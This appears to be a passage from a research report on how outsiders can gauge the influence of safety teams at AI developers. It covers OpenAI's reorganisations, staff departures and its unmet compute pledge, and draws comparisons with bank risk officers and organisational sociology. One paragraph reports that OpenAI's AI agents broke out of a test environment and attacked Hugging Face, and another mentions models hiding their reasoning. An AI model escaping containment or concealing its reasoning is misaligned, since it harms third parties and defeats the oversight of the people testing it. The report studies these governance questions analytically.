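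Internal auditors, however, are also employees, and the chief executive may influence their budget and careers. Auditors without technical knowledge may also check that a form is signed without asking whether the test behind it was any good. A separate reporting line to the board reduces the first problem, and hiring people who understand the models reduces the second. Outsiders still can't read the auditors' findings unless the company publishes them, which is one reason some people want mandatory audits by independent firms. Even an unpublished audit would help the directors, who at OpenAI can reverse a launch decision but may not know that one needs their attention.

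## Changes in teams, staff and resources over time

Outsiders can follow many changes inside a company from month to month, even while its published safety policy stays the same. They can learn from press reports and staff announcements when a company creates or closes a team, who runs it and whom that person reports to. Job advertisements and research papers give some idea of what the team works on, and former employees sometimes disclose how many staff or chips it had.

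Most of this information is about a safety team's resources, which don't show whether the company does what the team recommends. Changes in resources are still worth following because the company has to give something up to make them, as when an engineer moves from building products to safety testing.

### OpenAI's reorganisations since 2023

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Both men resigned in May 2024. Within days Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into broader research (Goldman, 2024).

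A smaller group, AGI Readiness, closed that October when its leader, Miles Brundage, left. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most work as well as people can.) Part of its work went to OpenAI's new chief economist, but Brundage didn't say where the other staff would go (Fortune, 2024).

OpenAI created a Mission Alignment team to promote its stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Sam Altman announced on 25 September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead it. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the company closed the team in early 2026 and moved its seven employees to other teams. Achiam became "chief futurist" and announced in July that he was leaving OpenAI.

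The largest change came that same month, when Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems since 2024, told staff that he was leaving. His work had included alignment and tests for dangerous capabilities. His departure followed a reorganisation meant to bring safety and research closer together. All the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, previously vice president of research and head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under her, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which cites a report in Wired.

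A careful count of safety team closures at OpenAI could range from two to four, depending on whether it includes Mission Alignment and Preparedness. Gizmodo described Mission Alignment as apparently the successor to Superalignment, although Superalignment did technical research and Mission Alignment promoted the company's purpose. The Next Web counted three dismantled safety structures, leaving out Mission Alignment but including the Preparedness team, which OpenAI denies having disbanded.

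### Does integration help or weaken safety staff?

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, defended the July reorganisation, telling Wired that safety needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. He wrote in his memo that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them after shorter cycles, which made safety work harder to coordinate.

This argument is reasonable. If a tester discovers in the week before a launch that a model hides its reasoning, fixing this may take months of retraining. A safety researcher who worked on the original design could have suggested another training method when changing it would have been easy. As section 1 explained, early influence may leave nothing to dispute at the launch meeting.

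Critics worry about independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* presents both arguments, and describes a separate safety team as a counterweight to the people working to make models more capable. The reporting line affects who hears about a disagreement. If a researcher and a safety tester share a manager, that manager can settle their dispute, and senior executives and the board may never know about it.

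Glaese's background makes the change harder to classify. She led alignment research, so by this report's definition she came from a safety team. Her title doesn't show whether her new job gives her more say over how OpenAI builds its models, or whether her bosses also judge her on how quickly new models arrive. More say would mean that a safety specialist has gained authority, but being judged on speed would give her a reason to be less demanding about tests.

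OpenAI gave much the same reason for folding Superalignment into research in 2024. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, saw some merit in that plan but granted that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counted the July 2026 merger as the second of its kind in less than two years. Chen's memo described the coordination problem as bigger than ever, so the earlier merger evidently hadn't solved it. He may well be right to blame the faster pace of work, but the problem's persistence is a reason to ask for evidence that another merger will do better.

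Several later observations would help to distinguish the two readings.

| What to look for | Evidence of an earlier role | Evidence of lost independence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests | They begin during training and lead to changes in the training plan | They begin late, or staff shorten them to fit a launch date |
| Published results | Reports include findings that are awkward for the product | Reports become thinner or come out after the launch |
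| Computing power | Safety researchers keep an allocation that product teams can't take | Safety requests lose whenever a launch is near |
| Disagreements | Safety staff take objections to the board without their manager's permission | Objections stop with the manager both sides share |

The number of delayed launches would be a poor test, for the same reasons that make won disputes a poor measure of influence.

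Some evidence already fits Chen's argument. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that it had held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra and that its new safety requirements slow down releases. The stage-by-stage reviews mentioned in section 2 also fit. However, OpenAI dates the stronger safeguards to an incident in July 2026, when its AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An incident that serious might have produced the same safeguards under the old reporting lines. Since the attack and the reorganisation happened in the same month, outsiders can't easily separate their effects.

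Critics can point to the later departure of David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's launches. He publicly faulted the company's level of care, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. His account is only indirect evidence about the new reporting line because it concerns the culture of the whole company.

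### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether new models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July and given areas such as biological and cyber risk to senior staff in existing teams. Several writers repeated the report, including Dent (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*.

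OpenAI denied the claim. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, adding that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) contains the same statement. The number of articles on each side means little, because the outlets that repeated the claim relied on the Financial Times and those that printed the denial relied on OpenAI's press office.

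The two accounts have more in common than the headlines suggest.

| Question | Financial Times | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Do staff still assess these risks? | Yes | Yes |
| Do different people lead on different risks? | Yes, senior staff in existing teams | Yes, research leaders under the head of safety |
| Did OpenAI disband the team? | Yes | No |

Only the last row is in dispute, and the answer depends on what counts as a team. The risk leaders and their staff all answer to Jain, so they are still a team if that means people who do related work under one senior manager. But if a team needs its own head and members responsible for all the catastrophic risks together, the reorganisation seems to have ended Preparedness. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run it since February, moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. OpenAI's statement didn't name a successor with his old responsibilities,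 so "disbanded" is an understandable description even if the company objects to it.

The Next Web raised the concern that no single team at OpenAI now looked at all the risks together. Suppose a model is fairly good at cyberattacks and fairly good at working for days without supervision. A cyber specialist and a self-improvement specialist might each find it acceptable, though the two abilities together are more dangerous than either alone. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group should still formally have this overview, since it covers every risk category under the published framework. However, the group mainly reads reports that others write, so it may miss a combination that no team tested for.

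The Next Web also gave the case for the split, which is that a central risk team can become a place where colleagues file warnings and forget them, while specialists who sit beside the engineers know the systems better. In early August, after the reported split, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because of the model's cyber abilities. So the company still had some capacity to restrain itself, although the tests behind that decision may have begun while the old team was in place.

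To learn more, an outsider would need the team's membership list from June and a list of who does that work now. It would also help to know whether each risk leader has their own staff and computing power, and whether any of them can ask for a delay without Jain's or Glaese's agreement.

### The promise of 20 per cent of computing power

OpenAI's Superalignment team is a rare case of a company quantifying the resources it would give a safety effort. When OpenAI announced the team in 2023, it promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over the following four years.

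About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never kept the promise. Its leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for graphics processing units, the chips that train and run AI models. Quartz reported that the team's budget never came close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI didn't immediately respond to a request for comment. In April 2026 a New Yorker investigation, which Tech Brew summarised, put the actual share at about 1 to 2 per cent.

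The size of the shortfall depends on how one reads the promise. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and its capacity later doubled to 200.

| Meaning of the promise | What the team should have had | Share of the doubled capacity |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the 2023 capacity, running all the time | 20 units | 10% |
| A fifth of one year's use of that capacity, spread evenly over four years | 5 units | 2.5% |

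If the team had 1 to 2 per cent of the doubled capacity, it had two to four units, too little to meet OpenAI's promise on either reading. If capacity had quadrupled instead, the same percentages would give the team four to eight units, and OpenAI could claim to have met the weaker version. The company might also argue that it planned to deliver most of the computing power in later years, or that alignment research by other teams should count. But it closed the Superalignment team after about ten months, so nobody can check what the team would have received.

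The refused requests are better evidence about influence than the percentage, because they show that the team asked for something specific and was refused. But chips were scarce, and product teams probably had requests refused too, so a researcher would want to compare how often each kind of team was turned down, and by whom. The team's failure to secure what the company had publicly announced still suggests limited influence, since it was led by Sutskever, a co-founder who sat on the company's board until November 2023.

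Outsiders lack the regular figures needed to repeat the exercise for other developers. To make such a promise checkable, a company would have to state the total that the share is measured against, the period it covers, and the kinds of research that count, and then report the result each year.

### Counting staff, job advertisements and papers

A safety headcount depends on who counts as a safety worker. A narrow count might include only people on teams with "safety" in their name. A wider one would add the engineer who builds filters for a chatbot, and perhaps the lawyer who checks the safety framework. If a company moves ten testers from its safety team into product teams, the narrow count falls by ten even if they all keep doing the same work.

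The best-known figure for one company comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024. He told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. This is one former employee's estimate, and it covers people concerned with the long-term safety of very capable systems, so it probably excludes many who worked on misuse of existing products.

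Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment researchers described the opposite trend in the same month, August 2024. They wrote that their group had grown by 39 per cent in the previous year and by another 37 per cent so far that year, which means it had nearly doubled. These growth rates don't show how large the group was compared with the rest of Google DeepMind, which was also hiring.

The most useful estimate for 2025 covers the whole field. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* goes through organisations one by one and estimates a total of about 600 full-time technical safety researchers, plus 500 people in non-technical work such as policy. These figures include non-profits and universities, and outsiders have to guess how many employees of a large company qualify, so they can't show whether the safety staff at any one developer grew or shrank. There is no reliable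 company-by-company count for 2026, and there is hardly any information about xAI to base one on.

Transfers between teams are sometimes easier to see than totals. In August 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. This took substantial effort away from products and involved more people than Kokotajlo counted in all of OpenAI's AGI safety research. But much of this work isn't safety work as defined here. Reliability engineers keep a service running, which customers want anyway, and privacy engineers protect users' data. The transfer shows that Anthropic's executives were willing to slow product development for these purposes, but not whether safety staff persuaded them to do it. A string of security incidents across the industry that summer gave them other reasons.

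Anyone can save a company's careers page every month and calculate what proportion of the advertised jobs are in safety. This proportion measures planned hiring, though, and a rise may only mean that the company is replacing people who left. An advertisement may also cover several jobs, or stay online for months after the company has lost interest in filling the position.

OpenAI's search for a head of preparedness shows how little a job advertisement reveals about what happens to the role later. The company advertised the post in December 2025 and had hired Scandinaro from Anthropic by February. He still held the post in July, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, but had moved to his narrower job by August. Someone tracking only advertisements would have recorded a new senior safety role and missed that it lasted about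 five months in that form.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), by Ilan Strauss and colleagues, classified 1,178 of 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025, or about 12 per cent, as concerned with safety and reliability. The papers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities, so the 12 per cent isn't the companies' own share. The paper found that the companies were concentrating increasingly on alignment and testing before release, and giving less attention to problems that appear afterwards, such as bias.

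A narrower rule for which papers to count gives much smaller numbers. Oscar Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, found 80 papers on safe AI development by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. The two counts, 80 and 1,178, differ partly because they cover different organisations and years, and partly because the two groups of researchers differed in what they considered relevant.

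Because safety papers are a minority, a few classification mistakes can also distort their measured share. If a company publishes 100 papers, 10 of them on safety, a classifier that finds nine of the 10 and wrongly includes five of the other 90 would report a safety share of 14 per cent. That is 40 per cent too high, even though the classifier labelled 94 of the 100 papers correctly. Using the same method every year may still give a sound trend, provided researchers don't start describing ordinary work as safety research because the label has become fashionable.

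A fall in publications is also ambiguous, because the company may be doing less safety research or may have become stricter about what staff can publish. The second explanation is plausible, since Brundage had trouble publishing some of his research at OpenAI, according to Fortune. Safety teams also do a lot of work that never becomes a paper, such as testing a model before its launch, and this is the work most likely to affect a release decision.

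### Why departures need a base rate

Between July and August 2026, OpenAI lost Heidecke, Achiam, head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams there. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists these departures alongside those of Brad Lightcap, the former chief operating officer, Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, and Fidji Simo, Altman's deputy, so the safety leaders' exits may not have been a protest. One of Axios's sources called the departures an overdue removal of weak managers, though that explanation is convenient for those who remain.

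Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va en plena fuga* (2026) also lists four people who had left earlier in the year, including former product chief Kevin Weil and Bill Peebles, the head of the Sora video team. Some had reasons unrelated to any dispute. Simo stepped back because of her health, and Kate Rouch, the marketing chief, was recovering from cancer. Achiam said he had been considering his decision for some time and thought he could work on AI safety from outside a large developer.

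That makes four leaders from safety or ethics and seven from elsewhere. Knowing whether safety leaders were unusually likely to leave requires comparing the share of each group that left. If OpenAI had 20 leaders in safety and 70 in other areas, then 20 per cent of the safety leaders left and 10 per cent of the others. If it had 40 in safety, the two rates would be equal. OpenAI doesn't publish these totals, and even the count of leavers is likely to be skewed because newspapers cover the exits of safety leaders more eagerly than those of managers in areas such as payroll.

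Kokotajlo's figures for 2024 allow a rough comparison because he gave a starting number. SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks technology workers' careers, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI kept 67 per cent of new employees for two years. If people leave at a steady rate, the share still there after eight months is the cube root of 0.67, or about 87 per cent. At that rate, about 26 of Kokotajlo's original 30 people would have remained, but he counted 16.

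If Kokotajlo's count is roughly right, ordinary turnover can't explain a difference this large. The comparison is imperfect because SignalFire's estimate covers new employees across the whole company, and Kokotajlo may have counted people who moved to other work inside OpenAI. People also leave because their colleagues have left, so the 14 losses weren't independent decisions. Still, this is much stronger evidence that something had gone wrong for safety researchers in particular than any list of well-known people who left in 2026.

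A high departure rate, even when it is real, has several possible causes. Staff may leave because nobody listens to them, or because a rival offers more money. At least seven OpenAI researchers went to Meta in 2025, and Heidecke's predecessor, Lilian Weng, left to co-found a company. A low rate can also mislead, since safety staff with no influence may stay for the salary or because they think their replacements would be worse.

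### Team closures at other companies

Other companies besides OpenAI have broken up such teams. Microsoft cut its ethics and society team from about 30 people to seven in 2022 and laid off the rest in March 2023, though it kept a separate Office of Responsible AI that wrote the company's rules. Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team in 2022. A year later it split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to generative AI products. In January 2024 Wired reported that Google was breaking up its Responsible Innovation group, which checked projects against the company's AI principles, after the group's leader left.

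These teams mostly dealt with fairness, privacy and social effects, and few of their members tested for catastrophic risks. The cases are useful mainly because "closure" can refer to quite different events. Members of Microsoft's team lost their jobs, while most of Meta's kept theirs and moved closer to the products. At Google, the important question was whether the people who took over the reviews could still send a project back.

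## Whether titles and reporting lines predict outcomes in other industries

Titles, reporting lines and committee rules would be much more useful to outsiders if companies with them behaved differently from companies without them. There are too few AI developers to test this well, so the best evidence comes from industries where researchers can compare dozens or hundreds of organisations. Banks are probably the closest match. They employ specialists to restrain colleagues who profit from taking risks, and they publish enough about those specialists and their own losses for outsiders to check whether one predicts the other.

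### Bank risk officers before the financial crisis

A chief risk officer is the executive who oversees all of a bank's risks, from bad loans to trading losses. Ellul recounts in *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* (2015) that weak risk management got much of the blame for the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. Researchers began to ask whether banks with stronger risk officers had done better.

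Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built a six-part Risk Management Index for 72 listed US bank holding companies (companies that own banks), which held 78 per cent of the assets in the American banking system. They collected the data by hand from public filings for 1994 to 2009, so outsiders could have collected it too.

| Part of the index | How common it was |
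|---|---|
| The bank has a chief risk officer or an equivalent | 80.6% of observations |
| The risk officer ranks as an executive officer | 40.2% |
| The risk officer is among the five best-paid executives | 20.5% |
| The risk officer's pay as a share of the chief executive's | 31.3% on average |
| The board's risk committee includes an independent director with experience in finance | 30.7% |
| The committee meets more often than the average bank's | 43.9% |

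Each observation is one bank in one year. The researchers combined the six parts into a single score using principal component analysis, which sets the weights so that the score captures as much as possible of how the parts vary together. This meant they didn't have to decide themselves which part matters most.

Ellul and Yerramilli use the ratio of a risk officer's pay to the chief executive's as a sign of the risk officer's standing. But US companies had to publish the pay of only their five best-paid executives, and the risk officer was one of them in only about a fifth of observations. The other ratios are substitutes. For most of these, the researchers divided the fifth-highest pay by the chief executive's and subtracted one percentage point. If the chief executive earned $10 million and the fifth-best-paid executive $3 million, the risk officer's ratio would be 29 per cent. Where a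 bank had no risk officer, they used the finance chief's pay if it was public. The researchers argue that these substitutes overstate the standing of weak risk officers, which should make a link with lower risk harder to find.

Their main outcome was tail risk, measured as the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5 per cent of trading days in each year, about 13 days. The average bank lost 4.7 per cent on such a day.

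Banks that had scored higher in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns during the crisis. A bank one standard deviation higher on the index (roughly the typical gap between a bank and the average) had about 11 per cent less tail risk. The researchers also followed banks from 1995 to 2010 and compared each with itself in other years. When a bank's index rose by one standard deviation, its tail risk the next year was about 13 per cent lower, which would turn a 4.7 per cent loss into one of 4.1 per cent.

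The main reason to doubt that strong risk officers make banks safer is that cautious banks may both appoint them and avoid risky loans anyway. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this explanation in their data. Banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk controls in the following years, and they didn't strengthen them more than other banks did. This suggests that each bank had a fairly fixed attitude to risk.

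Comparing a bank with itself over time rules out permanent differences in culture, but a bank that becomes more cautious may cut its risks and promote its risk officer at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore also predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their controls between 1998 and 2000, since those changes shouldn't reflect the bank's own attitude. Higher predicted scores still went with lower risk. This test isn't conclusive, because banks of similar size may share regulators and lines of business as well as governance habits. Ellul and Yerramilli think it is partly true both that stronger controls reduce risk and that cautious banks choose stronger controls and lower risk, and that the two explanations are very difficult to separate.

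The index also predicted outcomes better than its parts did. When the researchers split it into the risk officer's relative pay and the quality of board oversight, higher pay mainly went with better profits in the crisis, while better oversight went with fewer bad loans and lower tail risk. When they compared each bank with itself over the whole period, neither part had a statistically significant link with tail risk. The study therefore supports using a combined measure of rank, pay and board attention much more than it supports judging a company by a single item.

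By 2008, having a chief risk officer or equivalent was the least informative item because all of the banks had one, up from 40 per cent in 1994. *Risk Management at Crunch Time* also shows that the same title can cover different roles. Some risk officers wanted to be expert advisers on important business decisions, while others tried to build risk into the way the bank measured performance.

A 2009 study by Benjamin Keys and colleagues, which Ellul and Yerramilli cite, found that borrowers defaulted less often on mortgages from lenders whose risk manager received a larger share of the total pay of the five best-paid executives. Default rates are closer to the risk manager's work than a share price is, though a careful lender might again have both better-paid risk managers and better borrowers.

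### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, tested reporting lines directly. For the 85 large US banks with the necessary data in 2006, they measured share returns from July 2007 to December 2008. The average bank lost 26 per cent of its value. After allowing for size, capital and other characteristics, banks whose risk officer reported to the board did about 24 percentage points better than the rest, and banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did about 28 points worse. Results for return on equity, a measure of profit, were similar in direction.

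These differences are large, but they depend on very few banks. Only seven of the 85 had a risk officer who reported to the board, and only six had one who reported to the chief executive. If one of the seven did 70 points better than expected for an unrelated reason, that bank alone would account for about 10 of the 24 points. The researchers also had to estimate the effects of 14 other characteristics at the same time, which is a lot for a sample of 85 banks.

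Aebi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out hidden differences between the banks. A board that wants to hear from the risk officer directly probably worries about risk, and it might have kept the bank out of trouble under any reporting line. The result also comes from the same crisis and the same population of large American banks as Ellul and Yerramilli's crisis results, so the two studies confirm each other less than studies of two separate crises would.

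Some indicators that look just as sensible had no clear link with performance. Banks that gave the risk officer a seat on the executive board did no better than others. Having a dedicated risk committee was associated with returns about 31 points lower, but each additional committee meeting per year was associated with returns about 5 points higher. By these estimates, a committee would have to meet more than six times a year to be better than none, and the average committee met about four times. The estimates don't justify using six meetings as a rule, but they suggest that an outsider who checks only whether a committee exists may learn nothing useful, or even draw the wrong conclusion.

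### When banks had to appoint a risk officer

After the crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Under the act and the rules that followed, listed bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets needed a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer. Some banks already had them and others had to create them, which gave researchers something close to an experiment. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, used data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015 to estimate:

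effect = change in risk at banks that had to comply − change in risk at banks that already complied

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups, such as the end of the crisis. To test the effect of risk committees, the researchers compared 14 banks that had to create one with 38 that already had one, and found no effect. They also compared banks just above and just below the $10 billion threshold, and again the committee made no significant difference.

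The researchers found that risk fell less at banks that had to appoint a chief risk officer. The gap was 0.4 percentage points of daily share price volatility, compared with a typical level of 1.7. This is weak evidence that risk officers increase risk, because only four banks had to appoint one, and volatility at the comparison banks had risen more during the crisis, so it had further to fall afterwards. When the researchers left out 2008 and 2009, the difference was no longer significant. A later version of the study, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, finds no evidence of a causal effect from either the committee or the officer.

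This result may differ from Ellul and Yerramilli's because they measured how strong the risk officer and committee were, whereas Balasubramanyan and colleagues measured whether a bank had them. The two teams also defined a risk officer differently. Ellul and Yerramilli included a chief credit officer with bank-wide responsibilities, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues required the word "risk" in the title. Another possible explanation, given in LeBow College of Business' research summary *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2023), is that banks that stood to benefit had made the appointments before the law required them.

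When a bank voluntarily creates an expensive post, outsiders can infer something about how it regards risk, even if the person in the post achieves little. They can no longer infer this once the law requires every large bank to create the post. California's law and the EU's code of practice could have the same effect on AI developers' governance documents. The documents may improve, but it will be harder to tell which companies would have written them anyway.

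*The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), by Dobbin, Kim Pernell and Jiwook Jung, provides more worrying evidence. After many banks appointed chief risk officers around the turn of the century, their holdings of new and untested derivatives rose sharply. The sample was the 157 largest US banks, according to Ncontracts' *3 Reasons Chief Risk Officers Fail* (2017), and covered 1995 to 2010, according to Balasubramanyan and colleagues. The researchers suggest that the risk officers themselves encouraged the new products, because they arrived aiming to earn the highest return for a given level of risk.

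The appointments may also have made other managers less careful. Pernell told the University of Toronto that creating a senior post for risk signalled to everyone else that somebody was already dealing with it. In a related effect that psychologists call moral licensing, people who have done something responsible feel freer to be careless afterwards. An engineer at an AI company might similarly skip a check because they expect the safety team to catch the problem.

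But a bank that planned to buy complicated derivatives would have had good reason to hire a risk officer first, so the plan could explain both the appointment and the purchases. Derivatives can also reduce risk, so a bank's holdings are a weaker measure of danger than its losses. The finding is still useful because it concerns what risk specialists want, and a well-placed risk officer can use a great deal of influence to help the business grow.

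A single failure can make a title look more important than it is. Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for much of 2022 and collapsed in March 2023, and Legal Dive took the vacancy as a sign of the position's importance. The vacancy may well have contributed, but every bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a risk officer or equivalent in 2008, and many still got into serious trouble. How a board uses information about risk may be a better guide than whether a particular post is filled. *Risk governance*, a later study of US bank holding companies, found a strong link between tail risk and board practices for setting how much risk the bank should accept.

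### Structures that exist for show

Sociologists have argued since at least 1977 that a company may create a post without giving it any power. That year, John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations*, a theoretical article with no sample or estimates, that organisations adopt many formal structures because regulators, customers and professions expect them to. A school, for example, needs qualified teachers and an approved curriculum to count as a proper school, whatever happens in the classroom. When the expected structure gets in the way of daily work, the organisation can keep both by loosening the connection between them, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. People then avoid inspecting the work too closely and assume that everyone is acting in good faith.

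A bank would be decoupled in this sense if it appointed a risk officer to please its supervisors but let its traders carry on as before. Ellul and Yerramilli treat this as the main alternative to their own hypothesis.

Lauren Edelman tested part of the idea in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) by surveying 346 American organisations and tracing when they created equal opportunity offices and anti-discrimination rules after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The law prohibited discrimination in employment but left unclear what employers had to do to comply, and enforcement was weak. A visible office let an employer show good faith without settling how much its hiring would change. Organisations with closer ties to government tended to adopt these offices and rules earlier, as one would expect if they were responding to legal pressure.

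Edelman's evidence is about when and why employers created these structures. It can't show whether the offices were useless, because that would require data on whom the employers later hired and promoted.

*Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), by Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly, compares the racial and gender mix of managers at 708 private American workplaces before and after each diversity programme began. The workforce data cover 1971 to 2002 and come from reports that employers above a certain size must file with the federal government every year. The programmes' start dates come from a survey of the workplaces. The comparison allows for stable differences between workplaces and for national trends.

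Diversity training and diversity ratings in managers' performance reviews did the least to increase the share of white women, black women and black men in management. Assigning responsibility for diversity, through an affirmative action plan, a committee or dedicated staff, had the broadest effects. After a workplace created a diversity committee, the odds that a manager came from one of these groups rose by roughly 10 to 30 per cent, depending on the group. Training and mentoring also worked better where someone was responsible for the results.

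As with the banks, the relationship may not be causal. An employer that creates a committee may have just acquired a leader who cares about diversity and might have promoted more women anyway. The dates of the programmes also came from people's memories and company records, sometimes decades later. But a newly committed leader would probably introduce training too, so commitment alone doesn't easily explain why committees did so much better than training.

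Edelman and Kalev's team can both be right, partly because a structure can have a positive average effect even when many employers adopt it only symbolically. If ten employers each appoint a diversity manager, seven might do it for show and see no change, while three give the manager real authority and see the odds rise by 40 per cent. The average rise would be 12 per cent, so a researcher would correctly report that the post works on average, even though most of the appointments were symbolic.

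Someone hired to satisfy a regulator may still take the job seriously, collect figures and find allies. Kalev and her colleagues found that some programmes worked better at employers subject to federal affirmative action rules. Those employers typically had to make a manager responsible for compliance. Outside pressure can encourage companies to create offices for show, but it can also give the people in those offices bargaining power.

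Outsiders can therefore learn more about a safety team from the details of what someone is responsible for than from the existence of the post. In the workplaces Kalev studied, both a diversity manager and the government could check an annual count of managers to see whether it had changed. If an AI company makes someone responsible for safety but defines no result that others can check, the appointment lacks a feature that may have made responsibility effective in those workplaces.

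### Studies that measured informal power directly

Some researchers have avoided organization charts and titles by asking employees whom they work with, talk to and consult. Daniel Brass did this in *Being in the Right Place* (1984), a study of 140 non-supervisory employees at an American newspaper publisher. None of them managed anyone, so rank couldn't explain much of the difference in their influence.

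Brass mapped three networks: who passed work to whom, who talked to whom, and who was friends with whom. He asked supervisors and other employees how influential each person was. People in more central positions were rated more influential and were more likely to be promoted to supervisor. People also tended to be rated more influential when work could not easily bypass them. If every advertisement has to pass through one designer, colleagues have to keep her happy, even if she is at the bottom of the organisation chart.

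The same could be true at an AI company if only one engineer knows how to run an important safety test. But Brass's results don't prove that being central creates influence, because people may seek out colleagues who are already influential. The ratings also measure attributed influence, which has the weaknesses described in section 1. Promotion is a firmer measure, though managers may promote people because they know them.

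In *Assessing the Political Landscape* (1990), David Krackhardt examined whether knowing who goes to whom for advice is itself a source of power. He asked employees at a small entrepreneurial firm of 36 people whom they went to for advice and whom they thought each of their colleagues went to. He counted a link as real when both people confirmed it, then scored how closely each employee's picture matched the real network.

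Employees who knew more accurately who went to whom for advice had a stronger reputation for power, even after Krackhardt controlled for their formal rank and their own position in the advice network. Knowing who was friends with whom did not predict reputation for power. A safety researcher who knows that the head of product always checks with a certain engineer, for example, can try to persuade that engineer first. The causal direction is again uncertain, since powerful people may hear more about who consults whom. The study also covered a single small firm, which may not resemble a company with thousands of employees.

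These studies came much closer to measuring influence than any study of public filings, but their data are hard to collect. The researchers needed permission to question almost everybody, since a missing person can badly distort the map. If the one engineer whom everyone consults doesn't reply, the map loses its centre. Krackhardt's method also becomes impractical as a firm grows, because each respondent has to consider every possible link from someone seeking advice to someone giving it. There are 1,260 such links (36 × 35) among 36 people and 39,800 among 200.

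Outsiders have no such access to AI developers. They can see who writes papers together and who is named on a model's safety report, and could roughly map collaboration from these lists. But a safety researcher may write ten papers with colleagues without ever speaking to the person who approves launches. The company's messages and calendars would help show whether they speak, but it has good reasons not to release them, including its employees' privacy.

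### Comparing a handful of AI developers

There are too few AI developers to repeat the bank studies with them, so researchers can't test in the same way whether the bank results apply to AI companies. Aebi and colleagues' finding might suggest, for example, that OpenAI weakened its safety staff in 2026 when it placed them under an executive who also runs research, but that inference relies on evidence from banks.

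A correlation measures how closely two things move together. It ranges from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect straight-line relation, or −1 if one falls as the other rises. The smaller the sample, the stronger a correlation has to be before researchers can distinguish it from chance by the usual 5 per cent standard.

| Number of companies | Smallest correlation that would count as significant | Similar in size to |
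|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.81 | The leading AI developers |
| 12 | 0.58 | The AI companies whose safety policies SaferAI scored |
| 72 | 0.23 | Ellul and Yerramilli's banks |
| 372 | 0.10 | Aebi and colleagues' larger sample |

A study of 12 companies would usually miss a link between reporting lines and outcomes as strong as the 0.37 correlation between American lobbyists' self-rated success and their real results. Failing to find a link would therefore be almost no evidence that reporting lines don't matter.

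A positive finding would also be weak evidence. Suppose the safety head reports to the board at three of six companies, and those three have the best safety records. There are 20 ways to choose three companies out of six, so this result would occur by chance one time in 20. Researchers could easily try ten indicators, which would give them a fair chance of finding one that seemed to work just by chance.

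Researchers also couldn't allow for other differences between the companies. Microsoft sells software to businesses, Meta runs social networks, and Anthropic earns most of its money from its models. Any of these differences could affect how much harm a company's AI does. With 12 companies, a standard regression that includes 11 characteristics will normally fit the data perfectly, even if the characteristics have nothing to do with harm. Adding more years of data helps less than it seems to, because OpenAI has many of the same managers, products and habits in 2026 as in 2025, so the two years aren't independent observations.

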